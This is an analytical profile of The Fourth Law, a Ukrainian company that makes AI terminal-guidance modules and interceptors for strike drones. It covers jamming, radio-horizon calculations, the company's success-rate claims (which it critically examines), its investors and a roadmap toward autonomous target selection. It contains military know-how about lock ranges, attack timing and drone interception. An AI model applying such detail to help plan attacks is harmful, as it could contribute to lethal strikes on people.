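# The Fourth Law: the Ukrainian company that makes terminal guidance for strike drones

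## The company and the problem it set out to solve

The Fourth Law (TFL) is a Ukrainian defence company that makes automatic guidance for small attack drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who had co-founded the pet-camera maker Petcube, set it up in Kyiv in 2023, during Russia's full-scale invasion. Its best-known product, the TFL-1 module, steers a drone through roughly the last 500 metres toward a target its operator has chosen, and keeps steering if the radio link fails. TFL sells the module to other manufacturers and also builds its own drones. In December 2026 it merged with its sister company Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras.

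The module is for FPV ("first-person view") drones. An FPV drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. In Ukraine it usually carries an explosive charge and blows up with it. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*, Azhnyuk said a drone costs $400 to $500 and a standard 155 mm artillery shell about $4,000. He said that Ukraine built about 4 million FPV drones in 2025, that Russia built perhaps a fifth fewer, and that these drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on the front line. Azhnyuk is a supplier, and he gave no source for these figures.

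In a typical attack, a reconnaissance drone crew watches the area and sends the position of a target, such as a vehicle, to the pilot of an FPV drone. The pilot flies the drone there, finds the target on the video feed and dives at it. The flight can take half an hour, but TFL is mainly concerned with the last few seconds.

### Jamming and the radio horizon

The pilot needs two radio links to the drone, one to send commands and one to receive video. Electronic warfare, or jamming, disrupts one or the other with interference. Jamming the command link works best close to the jammer, where the jammer's signal is strong and the pilot's has weakened over many kilometres. The jammer is often on or beside the target, and according to Resilience Media's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Raises Funding in Its Quest for Autonomy* (2025), it usually breaks the command link within the last 500 metres. Azhnyuk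 says video jamming can cut off the pilot's view well before the drone gets near the target.

It is uncertain how many drones are lost to jamming. The trade site DroneXL, relaying a New York Times profile of Azhnyuk, reports that jamming makes roughly 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets. That seems too high for jamming alone, because it leaves almost no room for the other failures Azhnyuk lists, such as broken motors, pilots who lose their way and warheads that do not explode. DroneXL's own earlier reporting pointed to a miss rate nearer 80 per cent, and the site notes that both numbers come from limited battlefield samples. A range of 80 to 90 per cent is easier to believe as the failure rate from all causes.

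The other way to lose the drone needs no enemy action. Radio waves at the frequencies these drones use travel more or less in straight lines, and the Earth is round, so a low-flying drone far enough away drops out of sight of the ground antenna. From a height h above a smooth sphere of radius R, the line of sight touches the ground at a distance of about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by taking R as four-thirds of the Earth's true radius. With two antennas, one at each end, the distances add up, which gives the standard formula for the radio horizon:

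d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the greatest possible distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres.

On flat ground, with a ground antenna 10 m high, the limit is 4.12 × (3.16 + 7.75), or about 45 km, while the drone flies at 60 m. When it drops to 5 m, the limit shrinks to 4.12 × (3.16 + 2.24), or about 22 km. A pilot attacking a target 30 km away therefore has a good link for the whole approach but loses it in the dive, at a height of about 17 m. At 40 km, the pilot loses the picture at about 43 m.

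On real ground, a hill or a line of trees cuts the link sooner than the formula predicts. This fits Azhnyuk's account that the pilot may see nothing for the last 20 or 60 metres, and that at ranges of 30 to 40 km the link can start to fail at altitudes of 60 to 100 m. Those ranges are now ordinary. He says Ukrainian units have no interest in a drone that flies less than 20 or 25 km, and that many hits take place between 30 and 40 km. He contrasts this with the US government's Drone Dominance competition, where the longest distance was about 10 km. A contest at that distance would hardly show the problem, because with a 10 m antenna on flat ground the horizon is 13 km away even for a drone at ground level.

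Jamming and the horizon can both cut the link between a drone and its pilot after the pilot has found the target. With terminal guidance, the drone can hold its course to the target by itself from that point, so it no longer needs the link. Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones has attracted funding* reports that TFL named both obstacles as the reason for terminal guidance when it first showed its products to the public in July 2025.

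### Fibre-optic cable, the rival remedy

Another solution is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds behind it as it flies. The cable carries commands and video, so neither jamming nor the curve of the Earth can block them. The Russians were the first to use such drones in large numbers, but Azhnyuk thinks Ukraine has mostly caught up.

The main drawback of fibre is its weight. By his figures, the spool alone weighs about 800 grams and every 10 km of fibre adds about a kilogram, so a 20 km flight means about 3 kg of extra load. The drone therefore has to be bigger, with 15-inch propellers instead of the 10-inch ones on a regular FPV drone, and even then it can carry only one or two kilograms of explosive. The cable also makes the drone slower to turn. He puts the practical limit at about 30 km and calls 40 km very problematic, so fibre cannot cover many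 of the distances at which Ukrainian crews now fight.

Azhnyuk says the price of fibre also rose from about $4 to about $32 per kilometre within a few months in early 2026, because builders of AI data centres were buying up the same cable from Chinese factories. At those prices, the fibre for a 20 km flight went from about $80 to about $640, which is more than the rest of an ordinary FPV drone costs.

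Azhnyuk sells the competing product, so his numbers for weight, range and price may be biased. He grants that fibre solves the loss of the link in the dive. He also says one drone could use both techniques, because fibre makes the connection sturdier while onboard guidance takes over work from the pilot. When asked how much of the damage is done by fibre-optic drones and how much by autonomous ones, he said he knew but would not disclose it.

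### From pet cameras to weapons

Azhnyuk grew up in Kyiv in a family of academics, studied applied mathematics at Kyiv Polytechnic and lived in San Francisco from 2014 to 2020. His main business there was Petcube, whose cameras let people use a phone to watch their pets, throw them treats and play with them using a laser pointer. Petcube went through the start-up programme Y Combinator, raised $24 million, mostly from American venture funds, and has shipped more than a million devices. Forbes valued it at $36 to $50 million in 2021, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Azhnyuk often says that he used to make cameras that fling treats and now makes cameras that fling explosives, and he repeated the line in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

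He landed in Kyiv late on the evening of 23 February 2022, a few hours before the first missiles, and spent much of the next day driving west with his family. DroneXL, again following the Times, reports that he stepped down as Petcube's chief executive on the day of the invasion. He told NPR only that after the invasion he felt he had to "move on from Petcube". *Axon makes a strategic investment in The Fourth Law* (Lunden, 2026) dates the start of his war work to 2022, while Ukraine's Arms Monitor says he entered military technology in November 2023. These dates may both be right, since he says he spent the time between on other things, such as pressing members of the US Congress to vote for the lend-lease law of May 2022. He had no military training and says he had to ask himself whether he was ready to make weapons. He decided that not fighting back would be the immoral choice.

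By 2023 he had concluded that the war would last and that much of it would depend on software, because an update can improve every drone in service overnight. He started two companies at about the same time. TFL was to develop autonomy cheap enough to put on very large numbers of drones. Odd Systems, which he founded with partners and friends from Petcube, was to make thermal cameras, which form a picture from heat and let drones see at night. The two companies often supplied guidance and cameras for the same drone.

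The Fourth Law takes its name from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In his science fiction, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The meaning of the fourth law is less clear, and Resilience Media has published two explanations. According to its 2025 article, nobody has discovered the fourth law yet, and the company is looking for it by making drones more autonomous. Ukraine's Arms Monitor similarly describes a hypothetical addition to the three. A later Resilience Media profile instead connects the name with a law that Asimov himself added, under which robots may do harm to save humanity. That explanation suits an arms maker better, but Asimov called the added law the Zeroth, not the fourth, and ranked it above the other three.

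TFL names its products after Ukrainian writers, artists and thinkers whom the Soviet authorities killed or persecuted. Its own FPV drone, the Lupynis-10, is named for the poet Anatoliy Lupynis, who spent decades in Soviet prisons and psychiatric hospitals.

### Investors and Brave1

TFL announced its first outside investment in July 2025. It did not disclose the amount or name the investors, saying only that they were venture funds and private backers from several countries. Resilience Media lists the United States, Canada, Switzerland, Finland and Spain. Azhnyuk said he had looked for money for about 20 days before investors began to come to him, whereas at Petcube the search had taken "months and years". He still called funding for the sector ridiculously low, and often said that all foreign direct investment in Ukrainian defence start-ups roughly equalled what Petcube alone had raised.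 He may have underestimated that investment. Artem Moroz, who heads investor relations at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, put it at $40 million for 2024 and about $100 million for 2025, according to DroneXL.

The second announcement, on 16 February 2026, was an investment from Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and has a growing drone business. TFL confirmed the investment in a statement that Hubina (2026) quotes in *Ukrainian company draws investment to speed up AI development for drones*. The money was to go into research on new kinds of autonomy for defending cities and infrastructure against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at them. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said publicly that the world could learn from how Ukraine develops drones. The size of the investment is undisclosed, though Lunden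 noted that it might yet appear in a filing because Axon's shares trade publicly. TFL declined to tell Lunden how much it had raised in total or at what valuation, and neither company explained how they would work together beyond the investment.

Brave1, a cluster that supports weapons developers and connects them with military customers and investors, helped with this deal. After Smith met Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister and now its defence minister, Brave1 introduced the two companies and, in Azhnyuk's words, "supported the process that led to this investment". Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI* gives the same account, based on the press release. Laoun (2026), in *Ukrainian drone autonomy startup The Fourth Law secures funding*, also names Brave1 as a source of the money. The company's own statement credits the cluster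 only with introductions and help, and its version is safer to rely on because Laoun also dates TFL's founding to 2024, a year later than the other accounts. Brave1's online marketplace, where military units choose equipment, has also listed TFL's Lupynis-10 at 20,500 hryvnias, about $480.

Azhnyuk's connection with Brave1 may predate his company. In the Latent Space interview he said "We helped start" Brave1, and said the same of D3, an investment fund for defence start-ups that he associates with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Other sources report Schmidt's backing of D3, but only Azhnyuk's own account supports his role in the two organisations.

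### The merger and the sensor factories

By the time of the Latent Space interview, Azhnyuk was already saying that TFL and Odd Systems would probably merge. He announced the merger on 1 December 2026 at a defence conference. *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) reports that the combined company keeps the name The Fourth Law and drops the Odd Systems brand, while the Kurbas thermal cameras and Svitlych daytime cameras keep their names. Azhnyuk is chief executive, and Roman Medvediev, who took over Odd Systems from him in October 2025, runs the camera business. The companies have not disclosed the terms.

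Little will change for customers at first, because the two firms already sold their products together, to more than 200 drone manufacturers by their own count. Both say they cannot meet demand, and they expect a single company to raise output faster, spend more on research and get better prices from suppliers. Azhnyuk claims Odd Systems has made hundreds of thousands of thermal cameras, more than any producer outside China.

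The exception matters because China dominates the supply of the part that limits production. A thermal camera depends on a microbolometer, a sensor chip that detects heat as long-wave infrared radiation. In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies Launch Production of Thermal Imaging Sensors in USA and EU* (2026), Azhnyuk says that Europe makes fewer than 500,000 of these sensors a year, which Ukraine would use up in about five months. European sensors cost about five times as much as Chinese ones, he adds, are often worse, and are almost impossible to buy because European customers need them too. In an interview for Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026), TFL's communications director, Iryna Suprunyuk, called the dependence on Chinese components critical.

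TFL and Odd Systems launched Project Foundation in October 2026 to make the thermal sensors themselves. The project is based in Eindhoven, a centre of the Dutch semiconductor industry, and plans one production site in Europe, First Foundation, and one in the United States, Second Foundation. The names again come from Asimov, this time from his Foundation novels. The project aims to quadruple European output of thermal sensors and double American output within three years, with series production from 2027. By Azhnyuk's figures, quadrupling European output would yield at most 2 million sensors a year, while Ukraine uses about 1.2 million.

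The timetable is ambitious for a company that has never made chips. InternetUA's *Українські технологічні компанії запускають масштабне виробництво тепловізійних сенсорів у США та Європі* (2026) describes a mix of commercial partner factories and the project's own plants. The money is to come from the founders, investors, grants, loans and advance orders. TFL has not disclosed the total or how much of it has been raised.

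Three foreign partnerships go with these plans, some firmer than others. TFL has a memorandum of understanding, dated October 2026, with Performance Drone Works (PDW), an American drone maker with a factory in Huntsville, Alabama. According to InternetUA's *Українські тепловізійні камери "Курбас" можуть інтегрувати в американські безпілотники* (2026), the memorandum commits the parties to study whether Kurbas cameras suit PDW's aircraft and what it would take to build them in the United States, but it is not an order. TFL and the Danish defence company Terma are developing an AI-guided interceptor, a drone that hunts other drones. TFL is also working with RSI Europe on drone production in Lithuania under Build with Ukraine, a framework for making Ukrainian weapons abroad. Stanislavova gives no value, quantity or delivery date for any of these partnerships.

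## How the TFL-1 module works and how it has performed at the front

The TFL-1 is a small onboard computer for FPV drones. The pilot flies the drone as usual until the target comes into view, then selects the target on the screen, a step called target lock. The computer follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it until impact.

### From lock to impact

NPR described the sequence in October 2026 from a test field outside Kyiv. A TFL employee drove a dilapidated car along a dirt road, and a pilot with the call sign Professor flew an unarmed drone after it. He selected the car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched a similar test in 2025, in which the target was an old Lada in protective metal nets. A green marker in the middle of the screen turned red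 and the drone dived, but the operator took back control just before impact to save the car for the next run.

TFL says its software follows a target by recognising the object itself. It runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise tanks, light armoured vehicles and other targets. *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (Hubina, 2025) reports the company's claim that the system identifies the type of target and aims for its centre. The simplest trackers instead store the patch of pixels the pilot selected and look for the most similar patch in each new frame. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* notes that ordinary cameras have long done something similar to keep a moving subject in focus. Such a tracker easily loses a lorry that drives into shadow or behind trees, because the pixels change.

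A pilot with the call sign Mex described that kind of correction in the Reuters article *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025). He said his guidance system has learned what cars and motorcycles look like, so if he places the point some way off a car, it adjusts to the car. The article gives the distance as two to three kilometres, probably a mistake for metres. It does not name the system, but Mex serves in the 58th Brigade, which has flown the TFL-1 since March 2025.

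The module has three display modes: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting and blue for an enhanced neural-network mode meant for armoured vehicles, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, a summary of reporting by Le Monde. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that new operators can learn to use the module in about ten seconds. That must refer only to the lock, since Azhnyuk estimates that training an FPV pilot takes a couple of months. The module also has a cruise mode for the flight out. If jamming cuts the pilot's control, the drone holds its course until the link returns, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

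In most accounts, the module locks onto the target from 400 to 500 m away, though Azhnyuk also mentions 200 and 300 m. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Kolibri 10 Advance, which TFL and the manufacturer TAF Industries introduced in July 2026, can lock on from up to 1,000 m, even when the target is a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. With the same camera, a vehicle at 1,000 m covers a quarter as many pixels as at 500 m, so a lock from that distance should be harder to hold. TFL's own drone, the Lupynis-10, has a stated top speed of 80 km/h, so it could hit a vehicle moving that fast only from the front or the side.

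The operator in the 2025 test could abort because the drone was still in radio contact. Once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off, and Azhnyuk says it heads for the target "no matter what". At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers about 28 m per second, so the last 500 m take 18 seconds. In that time a person can walk 25 m, far enough to come out of a house and reach the vehicle under attack. From 1,000 m the drone needs 36 seconds. Locking on from farther away gives better protection against jamming and the radio horizon, but the pilot may have to make the final decision earlier, when the target appears smaller and less detailed.

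### What still goes wrong

Terminal guidance cannot help a drone that breaks down or gets lost on the way, or make a faulty warhead explode. A former operator writing in War on the Rocks calls FPV drones finicky, unreliable and hard to use. Bad weather can also ground them. Ukrainian soldiers said that cloud and rain limited their flights in the autumn of 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank.

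The lock can also fail. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" and said it coped badly with vehicles crossing uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the 13th Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. In one operation in Kharkiv Oblast, his team switched the AI on only after the first hit. He found such systems most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit says in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) that his unit's tests were "quite inconclusive" because the target had to stand out clearly from its background.

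None of these soldiers named the TFL-1. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were working on guidance in 2025, and some of their products were poor. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the rival developer Twist Robotics, says military interest in AI guidance collapsed between March and June 2024 after one company sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. Still, the complaints are relevant to TFL. Soldiers say AI targeting works best on flat, open ground, and in both tests that reporters watched, the target was a single car on a road. Tony, an engineer quoted by Le Monde, said reliable guidance was "extremely difficult", especially for recognising soldiers on foot without better optics.

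### The evidence on success rates

TFL's main claim is that the module makes drones two to four times as successful for about 10 per cent more cost. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that Azhnyuk made this claim in September 2025, and the company was still making it in December 2026. The claimed improvement stayed the same over those 15 months even though the software changed, new drones came into service and the number of users grew, so it looks more like a sales figure than a regularly updated measurement.

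A fourfold improvement is possible only for units that previously hit their targets no more than 25 per cent of the time. In 2024, The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* put the hit rate of most FPV units at 30 to 50 per cent and that of new pilots as low as 10 per cent. On those figures, even a perfect module could only double or triple a typical unit's success rate. Azhnyuk, however, told WhoWhatWhy that only about 10 per cent of human-flown drones hit their targets, which would leave room for a fourfold gain. Heavier jamming since 2024 may explain some of the difference between these estimates.

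Azhnyuk's most specific example is a soldier with the call sign Grom, who serves in one of the brigades that use the module. In the Latent Space interview, Azhnyuk said Grom's mission success rate had risen from 20 to 71 per cent. Some months earlier, he had told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20 to 80 per cent. If both figures describe the same brigade, the reported success rate fell as more results came in.

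Grom's rise from 20 to 71 per cent suggests that most of his earlier failures happened in the last few hundred metres. Leaving cruise mode aside, the module helps only after the lock, so if 71 per cent of all his sorties succeeded with it, at least 71 per cent must have reached the point of lock. If the same share got that far before he had the module, his hand-flown drones succeeded in at most 28 per cent (0.20/0.71) of the cases in which he had the target in view, and about 64 per cent or more of his failures came after that point. Strong jammers beside the targets could explain this. But Grom may instead have counted only the sorties that reached a target, or his unit may have received better drones at the same time.

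Azhnyuk also said that Grom's kill zone, the area where a drone is almost certain to destroy any enemy who enters, grew from 3 to 10 km. Crews usually launch from about 10 km behind the front line, so flights would have lengthened from about 13 to 20 km. Hills, trees or jamming might have kept 20 km out of reach before, or Grom might have switched to a drone with a longer range. The curve of the Earth cannot explain the earlier limit, because on flat ground at that distance, with an antenna 10 m high, the pilot would lose the picture only in the last 3 m of the descent.

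Le Monde reported success rates for two units that used the module. When one front-line unit tried it, all of the first ten launches hit their targets, including some in places the pilot's signal could not reach. The unit then ordered 30 more modules. The 412th Nemesis Brigade bought 100, and about half of its first 20 strikes in combat succeeded.

Both samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is 69 to 100 per cent for ten hits out of ten, and 27 to 73 per cent for ten out of 20. The second range includes both Grom's 71 per cent and the 30 to 50 per cent that most units achieved in 2024, when few drones had any AI. The Nemesis figures therefore do not show whether the module helped the brigade.

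The 58th Brigade's commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, called the TFL-1 "a truly effective system" that helps his pilots overcome jamming, particularly on special missions. He gave no numbers, and his statement was part of TFL's publicity in July 2025. Mex, whose account did not come through the company, told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away without AI guidance. His account is good evidence that the technique can work in combat, but one strike is not enough to calculate a success rate.

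TFL has not published the number of sorties behind the 71 per cent, or results from similar crews who flew without the module in the same weeks, so practice, better weather or easier targets could explain part of the rise. Azhnyuk also distinguishes between damaging a target and destroying it, and between hitting a lone soldier, a dugout and a radio antenna, but he did not say which of these results Grom had counted as successes.

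No independent body has published a measurement either, though the Ukrainian government may have some of the data. It rewards units for confirmed strikes with "e-points", which they can exchange for equipment. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025), TFL said that strikes with TFL-1 drones earn extra points, so someone must record which strikes used the module. Calculating a success rate would also require records of failed sorties. The bonus also gives crews a reason to choose the TFL-1 regardless of how well it works.

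### What a successful strike costs

Velhan gives the module's price as $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent as roughly $70. Both fit TFL's claim that it adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a drone, although in July 2025 the company said 10 to 20 per cent. The average cost of a success is simple to work out:

cost per success = cost per sortie ÷ success rate

A $500 drone that succeeds 20 per cent of the time costs $2,500 per success. With the module, the drone costs $550 and succeeds 71 per cent of the time, so each success costs about $775, or 69 per cent less. The crew also needs about 1.4 sorties per success instead of five. If each flight takes half an hour, that saves the pilot nearly two hours per success.

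The module can be worth buying even if Grom's figures are far too high. If it adds 10 per cent to the cost of a drone, it pays for itself once the success rate rises by a tenth, for example from 20 to 22 per cent. At the Nemesis Brigade's 50 per cent success rate, each success costs $1,100. If the brigade had managed 40 per cent without the module, each success would have cost $1,250, so the module would have saved 12 per cent. That would justify the purchase, but it is much less than a two- to fourfold improvement.

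Other weapons may still be cheaper for some targets. The former operator in War on the Rocks notes that a mortar shell or a munition dropped from a reusable drone costs less than $100. But he compares prices per shot, and shells also miss, so each hit can cost more than that.

### The drones that carry it

TFL's own Lupynis-10 carries 1 kg to a target 30 km away, or up to 3.5 kg over shorter distances. The company sells it singly or in sets of 100 with a ground control station. A version with a Kurbas thermal camera can fly at night. Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products* reports that both the drone and the module passed codification after the National Defence University issued a test certificate. Codification is the state approval that makes large military orders possible. In razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, Azhnyuk says approval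 took much longer than for an ordinary FPV drone because the rules for autonomous drones are stricter.

Most of TFL's growth has come through other manufacturers. By July 2025, more than a dozen had fitted the module to their drones. In September 2025 Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, made it standard on the Vyriy-10. The complete drone cost 18,500 hryvnias (about $448). *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) describes another version, the UB60D, from April 2026. The Kolibri followed in July. Militarnyi gives its range as more than 40 km, while specifications published days earlier gave 15 to 30 km, depending on the warhead. DroneXL suggests that the higher figure applies to a light load and advises treating it as a maximum.

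When the Vyriy deal began, Azhnyuk expected most front-line drones to have similar guidance within six to nine months, or by June 2026. TFL's modules alone did not reach most drones. In July 2026, according to DroneXL, Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules every month. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's FPV production in 2025 at 4.5 million, or 375,000 a month. If output has not fallen since, TFL's share was between 5 and 25 per cent. The forecast also covered rival systems, so it may still have been right.

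The number of units using TFL's guidance has clearly risen, but it is hard to say by how much. Le Monde reported about 20 brigades in November 2025. Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported more than 30 formations, and robotics.press' *The Fourth Law* (2026), a brief company profile, reported more than 50 units in March 2026. Stanislavova reported more than 70 units by December 2026. These counts are not directly comparable, because a brigade has several thousand soldiers and a "unit" may be much smaller. They also do not show how many of the drones each unit flies.

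Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* (2026) reports that products from The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, which have merged, are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones. That total covers cameras as well as guidance modules, so it is not a count of TFL-1 modules.

### Rival systems

TFL has many competitors and was not the first company to offer this kind of guidance. Ukrainian drones were already using software from NORDA Dynamics in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones* describes a module sold by Dwarf Engineering that also has a cruise mode and can strike after the link fails. UNITED24 Media names another Ukrainian developer, DoD Solution. Vitaliy Goncharuk, head of the technology company A19Lab, told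 Euromaidan Press in 2025 that fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations.

Foreign companies also supply Ukraine, usually with more expensive products. Ars Technica's *US company’s AI lets Ukraine’s cheap kamikaze drones track targets* reports a $100 million deal to put American AI on 50,000 Ukrainian drones. That is $2,000 a drone, at least 20 times the price of a TFL-1, though the contract may pay for more than guidance. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine also fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026. These strike drones have AI optical tracking and a range of over 200 km.

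More expensive drones do not always perform better. Ukrainian soldiers who tried the HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, told Die Welt that many crashed soon after take-off and few hit their targets. Helsing disputed this and told DW that the first results of its front-line tests were "encouraging".

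## The five levels of autonomy and how far the company has got

The TFL-1 is the first of five steps towards a drone that flies a whole mission without a pilot. Each step gives the onboard computer one more of the pilot's tasks. Azhnyuk says that he defined the five levels and that the industry then adopted them.

| Level | What the computer takes over | What TFL had made public by December 2026 |
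|---|---|---|
| 1. Terminal guidance | Steering into a target the operator has chosen | TFL-1, in mass production and combat use |
| 2. Bombing | Timing the drop on a target the operator has chosen | TFL-2, launched in 2025, with no published hit rate |
| 3. Target detection and engagement | Finding a target and deciding to attack it | A module that detects enemy drones but leaves the attack to the pilot |
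| 4. Navigation without satellite signals | Working out the drone's position and route | A general claim, with no named product |
| 5. Take-off and landing | Launch and return | A place on the roadmap |

### What each level hands over

Level 2 is for bombers, drones that drop a munition and fly home. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the operator marks a target and switches on attack mode, and the TFL-2 module then tracks the target, chooses when to drop the munition, releases it and climbs away. The operator takes back control for the return flight. Unlike an FPV drone, a falling bomb can't correct its course, so the computer has to allow for speed, height and wind before release. Ukraine's Arms Monitor calls the module operational but doesn't give the number in use. According to Stanislavova, bombers were among the drones that carried TFL's guidance in December 2026.

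At both of these levels, a person has looked at the target and chosen it. At level 3, which TFL's roadmap calls "Autonomous Search and Destroy", the computer searches the camera picture, identifies a target and decides to attack it. A drone that does this is an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Engineers can separate identifying a target from deciding to attack it, and leave the decision to a person. TFL's published products go no further than pointing out possible targets for a person to decide on.

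Level 4 deals with the loss of satellite navigation, which jammers can block or falsify. The drone must find its position some other way, such as by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* reports the company's July 2025 claim that its software works entirely without satellite navigation. The TFL-1 can easily do this because it only has to keep a target in view, but that does not show that a TFL drone can find its own way across 30 km. Azhnyuk told Latent Space in April 2026 that TFL makes autonomous navigation systems, but gave no results for them.

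Level 5 matters mostly for drones that come back. Consumer drones have taken off and landed by themselves for years using satellite navigation, so the last level is not necessarily the hardest. Azhnyuk says that once a drone has all five levels, a soldier can use a phone to tell it where he is and where the enemy is. The drone then takes off, flies to the area, finds and bombs its targets, films the damage and returns, with no further human decisions. This is what he means by full autonomy.

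### The Anti-Shahed module and the Zerov-8

TFL has come closest to level 3 in the air. Its Anti-Shahed module, launched in 2025, searches an interceptor's thermal camera feed for Shaheds, outlines any it finds in green and tracks them. The pilot still flies the interceptor and decides when and from where to attack. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the price as about $300, or $800 with the camera, and the claimed recognition accuracy as about 80 per cent. It does not say whether the other 20 per cent are missed Shaheds or false alarms. False alarms would matter more if the interceptor made its own decisions, because it might chase one that a pilot could ignore.

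In March 2026 TFL unveiled the Zerov-8, an interceptor built around this module. *Ukraine unveils new interceptor drone capable of speeds over 320 km/h* (Konyk, 2026) gives its range as 20 km and its warhead weight as up to half a kilogram. The module can detect a target from 1 km in ideal conditions and from 300 m in bad weather. The company claims this is two to three times the detection range of similar systems, according to Militarnyi's *The Fourth Law Develops Autonomous Interceptor Drone Zerov-8*.

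Detection range determines how much time the interceptor has. Azhnyuk says a Shahed cruises at about 220 km/h, and the Zerov-8 has a stated top speed of 326 km/h. From behind, it closes at 106 km/h, or about 29 m per second, so it needs 34 seconds to cover a gap of 1 km and ten seconds to cover 300 m. Head-on, they meet in less than seven seconds from 1 km, in good conditions, and in two seconds from 300 m, in bad ones. A person can hardly steer in two seconds, so autonomous guidance would help most in a head-on attack, though it would also be hardest there. Azhnyuk has said detecting and tracking a Shahed is easier than controlling the interceptor, and that speed, height, wind and the turbulence behind the Shahed make control harder.

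The company said in March that the Zerov-8 was in final tests of a full cycle of autonomous interception. It also planned to let external radars guide the drone towards its target. Nine months later, Компьютерное Обозрение still described the Anti-Shahed module as an aid that helps interceptors detect Shaheds, and TFL had not published the test results. If the tests succeed, TFL will reach level 3 against aircraft before it does against ground targets. That order makes sense because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, and the night sky contains far fewer things that could be mistaken for a target than a village does.

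### What the scale does not measure

Azhnyuk says the levels of self-driving cars inspired his scale, though the two do not match exactly. The car levels rank how much of the driving a person must do or supervise. Azhnyuk applies that test when he puts Waymo's driverless taxis at level 4 because a remote operator helps them out of trouble. His drone levels instead list functions, and a drone can have a later one without the earlier ones.

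Ukrainian units already use drones in this way. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes bombers that fly 35 to 60 km to their targets, more than 25 minutes each way. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. The developer Sine Engineering sells modules that fly a reconnaissance drone to its observation point and back while the pilot only turns the camera. Its chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, says reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy. These drones do part of the work of level 4, but a person still chooses every target. A drone that a pilot flies to the front and then releases to hunt for targets would rank lower, at level 3, even though it would leave much more to the machine.

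Azhnyuk does not treat the levels as a complete description either. He counts eight "dimensions" of an autonomous battlefield, of which the level is the first. The others are:

- the platform, such as a quadcopter, a missile or a ground vehicle;
- the domain, such as ground to air;
- combinations of drones, such as swarms and carriers;
- the environment, including weather, season and terrain;
- command and control;
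- supporting infrastructure, such as simulation and data collection;
- the number of systems in use.

Progress in one dimension may not carry over to another. In July 2025 Azhnyuk called TFL's software "easily transferable" from FPV drones to fixed-wing aircraft and missiles. Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported that the TFL-1 could not yet work on fixed-wing drones, because the company had designed it for quadcopters.

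### Forecast and outcome

In *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* (Kyiv Independent, July 2025), Azhnyuk said there would "definitely" be "singular demos" of full autonomy by the end of that year, but he did not say whose. On 10 April 2026, he told Latent Space that full autonomy was "happening as we speak", without naming a drone, unit or operation.

TFL's public demonstrations do not support a statement that strong. The test NPR watched in October 2026 was level 1, and the company's head of testing said humans select the target. The Kolibri strike drone needs an operator to lock the target first, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). In Stanislavova's December account of the company's guidance, a pilot also starts by picking a target. By then, no published account had described a TFL drone that chose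 its own target on the ground, let alone one that flew a whole mission after a single order. Azhnyuk's statement could be true if TFL has run secret trials, but outsiders cannot check it.

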